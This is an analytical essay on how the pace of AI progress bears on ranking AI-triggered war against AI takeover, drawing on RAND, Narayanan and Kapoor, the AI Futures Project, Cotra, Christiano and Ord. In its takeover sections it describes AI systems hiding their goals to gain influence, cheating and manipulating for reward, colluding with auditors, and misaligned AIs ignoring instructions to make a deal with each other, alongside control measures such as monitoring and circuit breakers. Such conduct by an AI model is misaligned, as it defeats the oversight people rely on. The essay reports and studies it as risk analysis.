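That happened with battleships too, but in earlier races a country could be behind and still hold off its rival. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 capital ships to Britain's 29, yet it fought the Royal Navy to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China deters the United States today with 16% as many warheads. The author thinks policymakers see AI differently, believing that a small lead could be decisive and that a country that falls behind might never catch up. They are also unsure what to race for, since deploying existing models widely may matter more than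 building the most advanced one.

This fear can cause harm whether or not it is justified, so the mechanism depends directly on what leaders believe about the pace of progress and only indirectly on the pace itself. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025), military technology specialists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe what American leaders have been told. Days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him that AGI would arrive within his term. In 2024, a commission set up to advise Congress on China recommended an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI first.

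An analyst with long timelines can therefore have good reason to worry about leaders with short ones. Ruth, the hypothetical deterrence expert who expects superintelligence around 2150, could still fear a war in 2030 if presidents expected superintelligence in 2031. The popular explanation leaves out this possibility because it is based only on the analysts' own beliefs.

The second mechanism is miscalculation, which can result from deliberate deception or from AI systems' own errors. The Chinese military has practised distorting what an enemy's AI systems perceive, and deepfakes have already misled the heads of nuclear powers. The systems' errors are hard to eliminate in war because no two wars are alike, so data from the last one may be misleading.

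The author worries more about overconfident people. Before the First World War, many leaders thought railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, so they rushed to war. The technology turned out to favour defenders, and four years of trench warfare followed. Many strategists now believe AI rewards whoever strikes first. They are also less able to check what their rivals have, because an analyst can count ships and warheads but can't measure how well a secret AI system will perform in battle. During the Cold War, Americans twice wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, first in bombers and then in missiles.

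AI could also reduce miscalculation. Rivals sometimes fight because each overestimates its own strength or underestimates the other's resolve, and better analysis could correct those mistakes and make a settlement easier. *Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that most writing on military AI neglects these bargaining advantages and concentrates on dangers such as "flash wars", which escalate at machine speed. The effect probably depends on whether governments trust their own systems more than they should, because a flawed system that makes a leader more certain is worse than no system.

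The third mechanism is the loss of time to think. A boost-glide weapon flies at about the speed of an intercontinental missile, but it can manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so the country under attack detects it later. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and choose a response. With these weapons they might have fewer than ten. In an emergency, people tend to fix on the first idea they hear. The author notes that many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban Missile Crisis came in its first days, and President Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them.

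AI has the least to do with this mechanism. According to the commentary, AI helps boost-glide weapons navigate and adjust their flight, but the warning time is short because of the missile's path. If engineers could have built nearly the same missile with conventional guidance, a war caused by the short warning would be triggered by the missile rather than by AI.

### Six pathways to a war that probably won't happen

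RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak discuss many of the same topics but reach a less alarming conclusion in their 2025 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. In RAND's summary, the six are shifts in the balance of power, preventive wars, easier aggression, social upheaval, accidents and bad advice from AI systems. The researchers conclude that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight catch some mistakes.

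So a security analyst may spend years studying how AI might cause a war and still consider such a war improbable. A count of publications meant to show what analysts fear would include this article as evidence that they fear war. The summary doesn't compare the risk of war with that of takeover, so it is consistent with ranking war first, ranking it second or considering both too unlikely to be worth ranking.

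The RAND article and the AI Frontiers commentary are more compatible than their titles suggest. If AI doubled the chance of a great-power war this decade from 1% to 2%, war would be more likely but still very unlikely. RAND's conclusion also covers only wars that AI directly triggers, which is narrower than the definition of AI-triggered war used here. If a war over Taiwan would have happened anyway, but AI-designed weapons turned it into a global catastrophe, it would not contradict RAND's conclusion.

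### Does the danger of war depend on slow progress?

The arguments for fearing war mostly don't depend on gradual progress, as one might expect them to if the popular explanation were right. The table combines the three mechanisms from AI Frontiers with RAND's six, some of which overlap. No study has measured how the pace of progress affects these mechanisms, so the last column is a judgement based on how each one works.

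| Mechanism | How it could lead to war | With faster AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Arms racing | Each side's investment frightens the other | Stronger, even if leaders only expect fast progress |
| Miscalculation | Leaders misjudge new weapons or their rivals | Stronger, because there is less time to learn |
| Shorter decision times | Leaders have only minutes to verify an attack | Little change, since the missiles already exist |
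| Shift in the balance of power | A state with a new advantage sees a chance to attack | Stronger, because gaps can open more quickly |
| Preventive war | A state attacks before its rival pulls ahead | Stronger |
| Cheaper aggression | Machines replace soldiers, so attacking costs less | Sooner, if factories can build the machines |
| Social upheaval | Leaders direct public anger abroad | Stronger, because people have less time to adjust |
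| Accidents | AI takes a military action that nobody intended | Probably stronger, if armed forces skip testing |
| Bad advice | AI gives leaders wrong or overly aggressive advice | Unclear: better advice, but more reliance on it |

None of the nine needs slow progress. Most could still lead to war if progress were slow, but they would be more dangerous if it were fast. Miscalculation is one example. The AI Frontiers commentary calls the early stages of an arms race the most dangerous, because nobody yet understands the new weapons. Fast progress keeps generals in those early stages, because each new weapon arrives before they have had time to study the last. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* similarly argues that during a rapid takeoff, people might not grasp what the latest technology means for strategy, let alone what will arrive within the year. They could then make large errors while behaving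 in ways that looked reasonable.

Preventive war is the clearest example of a danger that grows with the speed of AI progress, because a state has no reason to rush to attack a rival that is advancing slowly. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) covers the strategic side of a race to AGI. Mueller contributed to it, and Mitre and Horowitz were among the series editors, so these researchers have not considered only gradual progress.

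Replacing soldiers with robots could make leaders more willing to start wars. Of the ways AI could make war more likely, this one depends least on better software, because someone must first build the robots, which takes factories, metal and money. The effect is also uncertain, however fast AI progresses. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) says earlier research suggests that unmanned weapons might affect how readily leaders use lethal force, but that the impact remains unclear.

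The restraints on war may depend more on the pace of AI progress than the dangers do. Deterrence is safe if a state can hide its launchers faster than its rival learns to find them. Crisis management requires diplomats who understand what the other side's weapons can do, and institutions take years to adapt to a new technology. All of this is easier if AI advances gradually, so the RAND researchers' optimism is most convincing in that case. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 has reason to give the historical restraints less weight.

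Slow progress does strengthen the case for ranking war first in one respect, because it leaves more time for a war to happen before takeover becomes possible. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a catastrophic war. If superintelligence arrives in five years, the added risk by then is about 0.5%. If it takes forty years, with armed rivalry continuing throughout, the added risk grows to a substantial 4% or so.

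### How gradual progress lowers the risk of takeover

Slow progress supports ranking war first mainly by making takeover look less likely. Security analysts who assume gradual progress don't all do so for the same reason. Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, forecasts gradual change, telling 80,000 Hours that warfare with large swarms of drones would probably arrive over the next several decades. Jon Lindsay, a security scholar, is wary of the whole subject of AGI. He calls excitement about it "white hot" in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) and writes "that makes me suspicious". Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* limits its scope to existing technology, but adds that many of its points could apply to the next generation of AI. An analyst's focus on present-day systems therefore doesn't show what timelines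 they expect.

The fullest argument for gradual change is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products and from adopting those products, each of which has its own speed limit. Factories had electric dynamos for almost forty years before the gains showed up in productivity statistics, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

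They say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because both the benefits and the risks come mainly from deployment. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They accept, however, that their framework would not hold if strong AGI were deployed within a decade.

Narayanan and Kapoor approach takeover by distinguishing a system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. People worried about superintelligence tend to think that a sufficiently capable system will acquire power whatever anyone does, so they try to give it safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. They expect capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely but think people can remain in control.

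Narayanan and Kapoor propose many ways to do this. An organisation can audit a system before using it, monitor it in operation, give it access only to what its task requires, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can supervise more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor have little confidence in requiring a person to approve every action, because that person either starts approving everything without checking or loses out to a competitor who skips the step. This is a problem for anyone who relies on human approval to prevent an accidental nuclear war, although nuclear launches are rare enough that a leader could give each one full attention.

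Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to filter out dangerous systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with a factory. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can address with testing and with other AI systems.

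Much of this confidence rests on their prediction that AI will not greatly surpass people who have AI tools of their own. In particular, they expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading others to act against their own interests. If they were wrong about persuasion, control would be harder than they expect, because many of their safeguards depend on people who can refuse a system's requests.

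### Lowering one risk without ranking the other

Narayanan and Kapoor "explicitly exclude military AI" from their analysis, so none of this is a case for ranking war first. They agree that military AI is an area of concern, but say it involves classified capabilities and unique dynamics that need deeper study. Their comparison with nuclear technology explains why they treat military and civilian AI separately. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but they didn't race to build unsafe nuclear power stations, since an accident would have harmed their own citizens first. They expect civilian AI to resemble the power stations.

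They don't directly compare war with takeover, but they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk and say that nuclear war is not one. They mean that misalignment might turn out to pose no danger at all, and that research could settle the question. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was always either going to hit or going to miss, and further measurements showed which. Nuclear war is different because no amount of observation will show that the danger was zero all along.

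This distinction is about the kind of uncertainty and doesn't settle how large the risk is. Someone could think there is a 20% chance that misaligned AI is a serious threat and, if it is, a 50% chance that it causes a takeover. They would then put the chance of takeover at 10%, well above what most people would give for AI-triggered war, even though the risk is speculative.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, then inequality, mass surveillance, job losses and the erosion of democracy become far more important than the catastrophic risks they discuss. Someone who fully accepted their view might rank neither takeover nor AI-triggered war first. To rank war first, an analyst has to combine their argument about control with a separate argument about military rivalry.

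Horowitz and Kahn come closer to connecting the two, because they apply the premise of gradual progress to competition between the United States and China. They doubt that the race to AGI has a finish line, since researchers can't agree on what AGI is. A German engineer built the modern combustion engine in 1876, but companies around the world profited from cars, and Ford came to dominate the market through better production methods. If AI is similar, the first country to make a breakthrough won't be able to lock the others out. Horowitz and Kahn want Washington to prepare for a long competition and concentrate on adoption, as China already does with its plan for widespread industrial use of AI by 2027.

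Their essay is about how to compete and does not compare war with takeover, but its conclusions matter for both. If no country can gain a decisive strategic advantage from AGI, countries have much less reason to start a preventive war over it. If progress were gradual and leaders knew it, the danger of war from arms racing would fall along with the danger of takeover. The war-first ranking looks strongest when progress is gradual enough for people to stay in control but leaders are convinced that it isn't.

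### Testing the premise against the evidence of 2026

Horowitz and Kahn's case is weakest on the technology itself. They wrote soon after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, which they considered a normal advance, and they listed shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory among the problems that had persisted since 2022. Frontier models have improved a great deal since they wrote, so the list is a poor guide to what systems can do now. Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned against relying on that kind of evidence, saying in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone who adopted their view out of disappointment with GPT-5 may not have understood it.

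Adoption is the better test, and the results differ greatly between civilian and military life. Scott Sullivan, who teaches law at the US Military Academy at West Point, accepts in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026) that civilian institutions are adopting AI slowly. He points to health care, where good tools exist but doctors fear liability and prefer methods they trust. He gives examples rather than statistics, so this is modest support for the premise of gradual progress. Adoption also might not stay gradual. *AI is not normal technology* grants that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology.

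Sullivan describes a sprint to adopt AI in the American armed forces. In its AI strategy, the Pentagon says that "speed wins" and threatens to review the funding of exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI. In 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic to develop competing systems in parallel, and it has since given frontier AI tools to millions of personnel. On 27 February 2026 it labelled Anthropic a national security risk because the company had limited military use of its models. Less than a day later, American forces reportedly used Anthropic's model, Claude, as they began operations against Iran.

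Sullivan argues that the usual checks on new technology work badly in war. A company that deploys a faulty product may lose customers or face a lawsuit. When a military system fails, taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear most of the consequences, and secrecy makes the failure hard for outsiders to detect. With AI tools, the Israeli military went from identifying about 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day, roughly 730 times as many. The accuracy of those tools is still disputed because hardly anyone outside the military can check it.

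The Iran war also somewhat supports the AI Frontiers commentary's claim about nuclear weapons. All sides used AI heavily, and American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. But the author found no evidence linking AI to the decision to go to war, and no sign of machines taking over nuclear decisions. One war is weak evidence about rare disasters, but it does suggest that armed forces can adopt AI very quickly for conventional fighting while keeping it out of nuclear launch decisions.

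Sullivan's evidence matters for takeover as well as for war. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people will stay in control depends on systems having to prove themselves in minor tasks before anyone gives them important ones. Under the Pentagon's strategy, Sullivan reports, officials are to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". If a misaligned system ever received dangerous amounts of power before anyone had tested it properly, a military in a hurry would be a likely place for it to happen. The argument that slow adoption rules out takeover is therefore weakest for militaries, whose haste also makes war more likely.

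## The case for ranking takeover first, and the pace of progress it assumes

People who fear takeover most can accept nearly all of the case for fearing war, including that leaders misjudge each other and that AI will make some crises more dangerous. They put takeover first because they think it is more likely than a catastrophic war, or because they think humanity could recover from a war but not from a takeover.

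Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describes what worries those who rank takeover first. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, was speaking for himself in a series of lectures. He said that after a takeover, AI systems would control Earth as humans do now, and that Donald Trump would have no more chance of stopping them than a private citizen has of stopping the US military.

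### Four steps to losing control

The argument that AI could take over has four steps: AI becomes able to outmanoeuvre people, some systems have goals nobody intended, those systems gain power, and people can't take it back.

Experts can disagree about both when AI will be able to outmanoeuvre people and whether it ever will. Someone who expects this in 2080 will leave takeover out of any forecast that ends in 2050. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, doubt that AI will greatly surpass people who have AI tools of their own. If they are right, the argument for ranking takeover first fails at this step, however fast AI improves.

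Unintended goals come from the way developers train AI systems, so timelines matter less here. According to Christiano, current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Slower progress would give researchers more time to find better methods, but a developer who still used today's methods in 2060 would presumably have the same problem.

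Whether such a system could gain power depends most on how fast it improves. If it improved much faster than everything around it, it might get past human defences before anyone understood the danger. If progress were slow, it would face armies, police forces and other AI systems of similar ability. It would then need allies among those systems, or people who kept giving it more responsibility.

A takeover could become irreversible at either speed. An AI system with far better weapons could defeat humans. Even without such weapons, AI systems could become so important to power grids, food supplies and armed forces that switching them off would kill millions of people.

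Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI gives one of the fullest versions of the argument. He has said he meant the argument to cover fast and slow takeoffs, and both a single dominant system and many competing ones. So evidence that takeoff will be slow doesn't refute it, though such evidence may make one step, AI systems gaining power, much less likely.

### Cotra's claim that the dispute is about timelines

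A decade ago, people argued about whether AGI was more than a century away or might come within twenty years. Ajeya Cotra observes in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that today even people who are fairly relaxed about existential risk often expect AGI within five or ten years, or think it has already arrived. They still disagree with more worried people about how dangerous this is. Cotra thinks the dispute is "secretly still mostly about timelines". She suspects many of the relaxed people expect AGI soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world.

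She measures that second expectation by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technology would make in each calendar year once AI had automated science. To compare different views, she supposes that AI automates science in 2028.

On the fast view, once AI has fully automated AI research, it improves itself within months until it is unfathomably superhuman. Physical technology hardly changes during those months, because the improvement is all in software. Then, within months, weeks or even days, the AI invents things that would have taken human scientists centuries, such as machines built molecule by molecule and spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light.

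On the slow view, AI still helps to build better AI, but machines also have to take over the physical work of making chips and running the factories that supply them. People would see these changes before AI could fully replace scientists. The world would still become unrecognisable within years after that, a pace that few economists or generals would call slow.

The sceptics, as Cotra understands them, expect no takeoff. They think that even with science automated, rich economies might keep growing at 2% a year for a little longer, or perhaps grow half a percentage point faster.

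This quantity affects whether anyone could gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it is *r*, and one country is *L* years ahead of its rivals in AI, that country's lead in physical technology is roughly *r* × *L*. When *r* is 1.5, a six-month lead in AI amounts to nine months of progress in physical technology, which rivals could tolerate. When *r* is 400, it amounts to two centuries, and the rivals' armies would be useless. A six-month lead in AI is realistic. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cited an analysis that put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones.

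AI might also help the rivals catch up. If they could copy or steal advances *s* times as quickly as before, the lead would shrink to *r* × *L* / *s*. If copying sped up as much as research, *s* would equal *r* and the leader would be no further ahead than it would be today. The true value of *s* is probably between 1 and *r*, because copying a technology depends on people and institutions that AI may not speed up as much as research.

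The assumed pace of progress also affects the risk of extinction. An AI that killed everyone while it still relied on human technicians would soon lose its electricity. Cotra answers that systems with far-future technology could release a plague and then move into tiny self-replicating computers, so they would no longer need humans. To survive without a takeoff, a system would have to keep people alive, at least until robots could maintain its power stations and data centres.

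Cotra presents this as a suspicion about what other people believe, and she has no survey to support it. The sceptics she describes aren't specifically security analysts. She also doesn't compare takeover with war, and her argument explains how alarmed people are better than which danger alarms them most. Fast progress could also make people fear war, because a country about to have weapons two centuries more advanced would give its rivals a strong reason to attack first.

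Cotra's cases suggest how the ranking might change with speed. In the fast case, rivals would see little in the physical world until it was too late to respond, which leaves less opportunity for a war and more for a takeover. In the slow case, they would see automated factories and new weapons appear over several years, and would have both time and reason to strike. War might therefore be most likely in the case that alignment researchers call slow. Cotra doesn't draw this inference herself, but if it is right, takeoff speed matters to the ranking even among people who all expect dramatic change.

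### The reply to the normal-technology view

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. Its staff replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Their main disagreement is that they expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and eventually to become capable enough that the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe won't matter.

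They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, although the boldest ones determine the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool for detecting sepsis, but 76% of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The users who matter for a takeover are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and a factory owner who refuses to automate can't slow down a laboratory that is using AI to build better AI.

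These figures weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less than they seem to. The argument was about how slowly people give AI real power, and a doctor who asks a chatbot about a treatment plan still decides what to prescribe. The point about AI companies is a stronger objection, because a company can hand research over to its own systems without asking a regulator or a customer.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that AI has to learn from the real world at the real world's pace, as self-driving cars did over two decades. The AI Futures writers reply that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. They think the cars took so long because current AI needs far more data than people do, and that this may change. A commenter objected that evolution may have given teenagers brain circuits for balance and movement that driving can reuse. If so, a machine would need more than better use of data to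 match them.

The two sides also disagree about the upper limit. The AI Futures writers see no reason to think the best human forecasters or persuaders are close to the best possible, because each generation has so often surpassed the experts of the last. The same reader pointed out that human records tend to improve by smaller and smaller amounts, as one would expect near a limit. Evidence about humans can't settle this, because the question is what a machine could do.

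Narayanan and Kapoor had called misalignment a speculative risk but said that nuclear war was not one. Part of the AI Futures writers' reply is that forecasts of nuclear war are shaky too. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed by a factor of ten over the yearly risk of dying in one. The AI Futures writers admit that AI is harder to forecast, but they think the difference is only one of degree. If they are right, an analyst can't rank war first just because its probability is better established.

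They also concede that monitoring and restricting AI systems could work well while AI is close to human level, and might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They fear takeover because they don't expect AI to stay that limited. How capable AI eventually becomes therefore matters at least as much to their case as how fast it progresses. They add that a crisis 25, 50 or even 200 years away would be a problem for our children and would still deserve preparation now. So they would still worry about takeover if progress were slow, though they don't say whether they would then worry about war more.

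War does have a part in their fast scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis, and the AI Futures writers object that military competition is central to any arms race. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China each rely on a misaligned AI for protection against the other. The two systems ignore their instructions and make a deal with each other. A government that feared only war would have followed the same path, since each country gave its AI power to protect itself from the other.

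Narayanan and Kapoor later worked with members of the AI Futures Project on the Asterisk essay and accepted in it that strong AGI within a decade would break their framework. For these two camps, at least, much of the disagreement about how alarmed to be stems from disagreement about what AI will be able to do and when.

### How soon the AI Futures Project expects it

The group's dates have moved both earlier and later. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that *AI 2027* lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026.

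Kokotajlo's timelines then shortened again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This is a lower bar than AGI, so the date isn't directly comparable with the earlier AGI forecasts.

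A simple calculation shows roughly where such dates come from. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use "uplift" to mean how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it, and assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

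A study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found an uplift of at most 1.2, although METR thought its results were too low. Starting from 1.2 would delay the milestone by only about a year. The assumption that the doubling will continue matters much more. Lifland and colleagues got similar dates from AI companies' revenue and from the length of the tasks AI can complete, but both methods also extrapolate recent trends. Brendan Halstead found the model overconfident and put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%.

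The forecasts also assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible and that no government slows it down. An analyst who expects regulation, or a war over Taiwan that cuts off chips, could therefore give a much later date without disagreeing about the technology.

In November 2026 many of these forecasters became more alarmed. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all". It also quotes Cotra as saying that AI systems that had been through such a feedback loop could "very easily overpower human civilization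 in a conflict".

There are reasons to doubt the new dates. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the METR report. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers AI that can fully automate AI research a serious possibility for 2027 but, unlike the AI Futures Project, puts the chance below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more sceptical. He argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that it manages much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

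Some people with these timelines clearly rank takeover first. Christiano sees a high risk of it within three years and told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely way for most of them to die, which puts it above war and cancer. Kokotajlo has estimated about a 70% chance that the current path ends in a catastrophe such as human extinction, according to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü.

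Christiano thinks the chance of takeover would be something like 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes it is much lower in practice, because they won't take the very fastest route. But his slower route involves deliberate caution. If progress were slow only because the technology was difficult, developers might take no extra precautions, so we can't infer from his answer how he would rank the risks in that case.

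### Takeovers that happen slowly

The best-known story of a gradual takeover is also by Christiano. His 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two ways people could lose control without any sudden leap in AI.

In one, companies and governments give many AI systems goals that are easy to measure. A police system reduces reported crime, and an investment system increases wealth on paper. As the systems get very good at this, manipulating the measurements eventually becomes easier for them than making people safer or richer. Human wishes influence events a little less each year, so nobody can point to a day when people lost control.

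In the other, training accidentally produces systems that seek influence. They behave well because good behaviour gets them more responsibility, and people come to depend on them. Then, when society is already in trouble, perhaps because of a natural disaster, a serious cyberattack or a conflict between states, many systems fail or stop cooperating at once, and people are too weak to recover. War could therefore make a takeover possible, even if no AI system started it.

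A slow takeover gives people more warning. If the AI running a factory colluded with the AI auditing it, investigators might discover the fraud and learn something about how such systems fail. But they might learn the wrong lesson and choose a quick fix that stops the visible cheating but leaves systems that wait until nobody can catch them. A run of accidents might also damage the institutions people would need to respond.

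"Slow" again means something different here from what a security analyst would expect. Christiano wrote that rapid progress would make both problems worse, but he would be scared even if people had several years to deal with them. Several years is long compared with the weeks or months of the fast scenarios, but very short compared with the decades Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, or the century or more that Ruth, the hypothetical deterrence expert, expects between AGI and superintelligence.

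*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a process that could last much longer. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need employees and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, governments and companies have less reason to serve people, even if no AI system plots against anyone. People could go on voting and owning shares while their votes and shares mattered less and less.

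This story fits gradual adoption quite well, because each step makes sense to the company or government that takes it. But some versions of it aren't takeovers in the sense used here. If every system did exactly what its owner intended and most people's interests were still ignored, the cause would be human choices and badly designed institutions. That outcome wouldn't be war either, so someone who fears it most would be ranking a third danger first.

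Neither Christiano's essay nor the paper on gradual disempowerment compares its danger with war, so neither shows how its authors would rank the two if progress were slow. The 2020 survey of safety researchers is indirect evidence. Two of its scenarios, influence-seeking and easy-to-measure goals, came from Christiano's essay, and together they got about twice the average estimate for war. So these researchers ranked takeover above war even without a sudden leap. But the survey didn't ask them to assume slow progress, and many may have imagined the change taking the several years that worried Christiano, or less.

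### Researchers who expect a longer wait

It would be more informative to ask alignment researchers who think advanced AI is decades away which risk they put first. There are few of them, because even sceptics now expect it sooner than they once did. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as a good example of someone with long timelines. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

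Ord comes close to meeting the test, although he studies existential risk in general rather than specializing in alignment. His median estimate is 2038 for the arrival of AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if misaligned. His 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war.

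That is a ratio of a hundred to one, even though Ord didn't think superhuman AI was certain to arrive within the century. The ratio is so high partly because he counts only catastrophes that end civilisation for good, and a nuclear war could kill billions without doing that. It also leaves out some of the harm that war could do. Ord thinks a war between great powers would make other existential risks worse. For example, a desperate government might hand its defence to an untested AI.

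In *Broad Timelines*, Ord considers how the world might differ if transformative AI arrived in 2035 rather than 2028. China might have invaded Taiwan by then, cutting the West off from its biggest source of chips. American export controls might have pushed China to build a better chip industry. A longer wait therefore leaves more time for the war that security analysts fear, as well as more time to prevent a takeover. Ord doesn't say whether this changes how he would rank the two risks.

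He also shows why it is hard to infer a conditional ranking from what forecasters with short timelines say. The distribution he reports for Kokotajlo, which predates the alarm of November 2026, gave 2030 as the median for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But it also gave a 24% chance that such AI would arrive in 2037 or later, after the next two presidential terms. When someone with that distribution ranks takeover first, they are averaging over fast and slow futures, and takeover might rank first only because it is so likely in the fast ones.

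### Which takeovers need speed

The table sorts the main takeover stories by the pace of AI progress they require. Nobody has measured that pace, so the judgements in the second column are based on how each story works.

| Story | Pace it needs | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| One system suddenly outgrows everyone else | Weeks or months | Software can improve without new factories |
| AI companies automate research during an arms race, as in *AI 2027* | Months to a few years | Governments deploy AI they can't check |
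| Influence-seeking systems spread through society | Years, possibly decades | Systems hide their goals for as long as that takes |
| Easy-to-measure goals crowd out human wishes | Years or decades | People can't correct the measurements |
| Gradual disempowerment | Decades would be enough | Institutions stop needing people |

The first two stories would become very unlikely if progress were slow. The influence-seeking story would still be possible but less plausible, since each extra year would give people another chance to discover the systems' goals. The last two barely depend on fast progress, but they are also the least clear cases of takeover, because people may keep some of their influence or may have intended each step.

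Slow AI progress could lead to two very different outcomes. AI might improve gradually for a century and still end up far more capable than people. Ord's estimates suggest that someone who expected this could reasonably still rank takeover first, at least when counting only permanent catastrophes. Or AI might level off near the abilities of skilled people with good tools. The AI Futures writers accept that control might then work indefinitely, which would remove most of their reason for ranking takeover above war. In a survey that told both professions only to assume slow progress, each respondent would have to decide which outcome was meant.

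## How security scholars rank the risks when they accept that AGI is near

If timelines alone explained which risk experts fear most, a security scholar who came to expect AGI soon would start to fear takeover more than war. Nobody has tracked a group of scholars through that change, so the next best evidence is what they write when an editor asks them to take AGI seriously.

In 2025, RAND and Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned five papers on the race to AGI from Kreps and colleagues. Five of the six authors study international security. The sixth, Miles Brundage, is an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. The six expect AGI at different times, so comparing their papers gives some idea of whether those who expect it sooner are more afraid of losing control of it.

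| Author | Expected arrival of AGI | Main danger | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage | By the end of 2027 | Accidents, misuse and war, all likelier in a race | Lists it as one of four kinds of crisis |
| Vaynman and Volpe | Early to mid-2030s | Military AI that rivals can hide behind civilian AI | Focus on arms control |
| Mueller | Not before the 2030s | Attacks on a rival's AI programme | Sets it aside in a footnote |
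| Kreps | In 15 to 30 years | Miscalculation before AGI arrives | Discusses only faulty outputs that mislead leaders |
| Fearon | Gives no date | Terrorism and mass subversion | Has no "considered views" |

The dates are only roughly comparable, because the editors let each author define AGI. Brundage's date covers computer work but not robotics. Mueller means a system that can improve itself, and he thinks it would take more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces. Fearon uses "AGI" for everything from current language models to superintelligence, and says his argument doesn't depend critically on when the later stages arrive.

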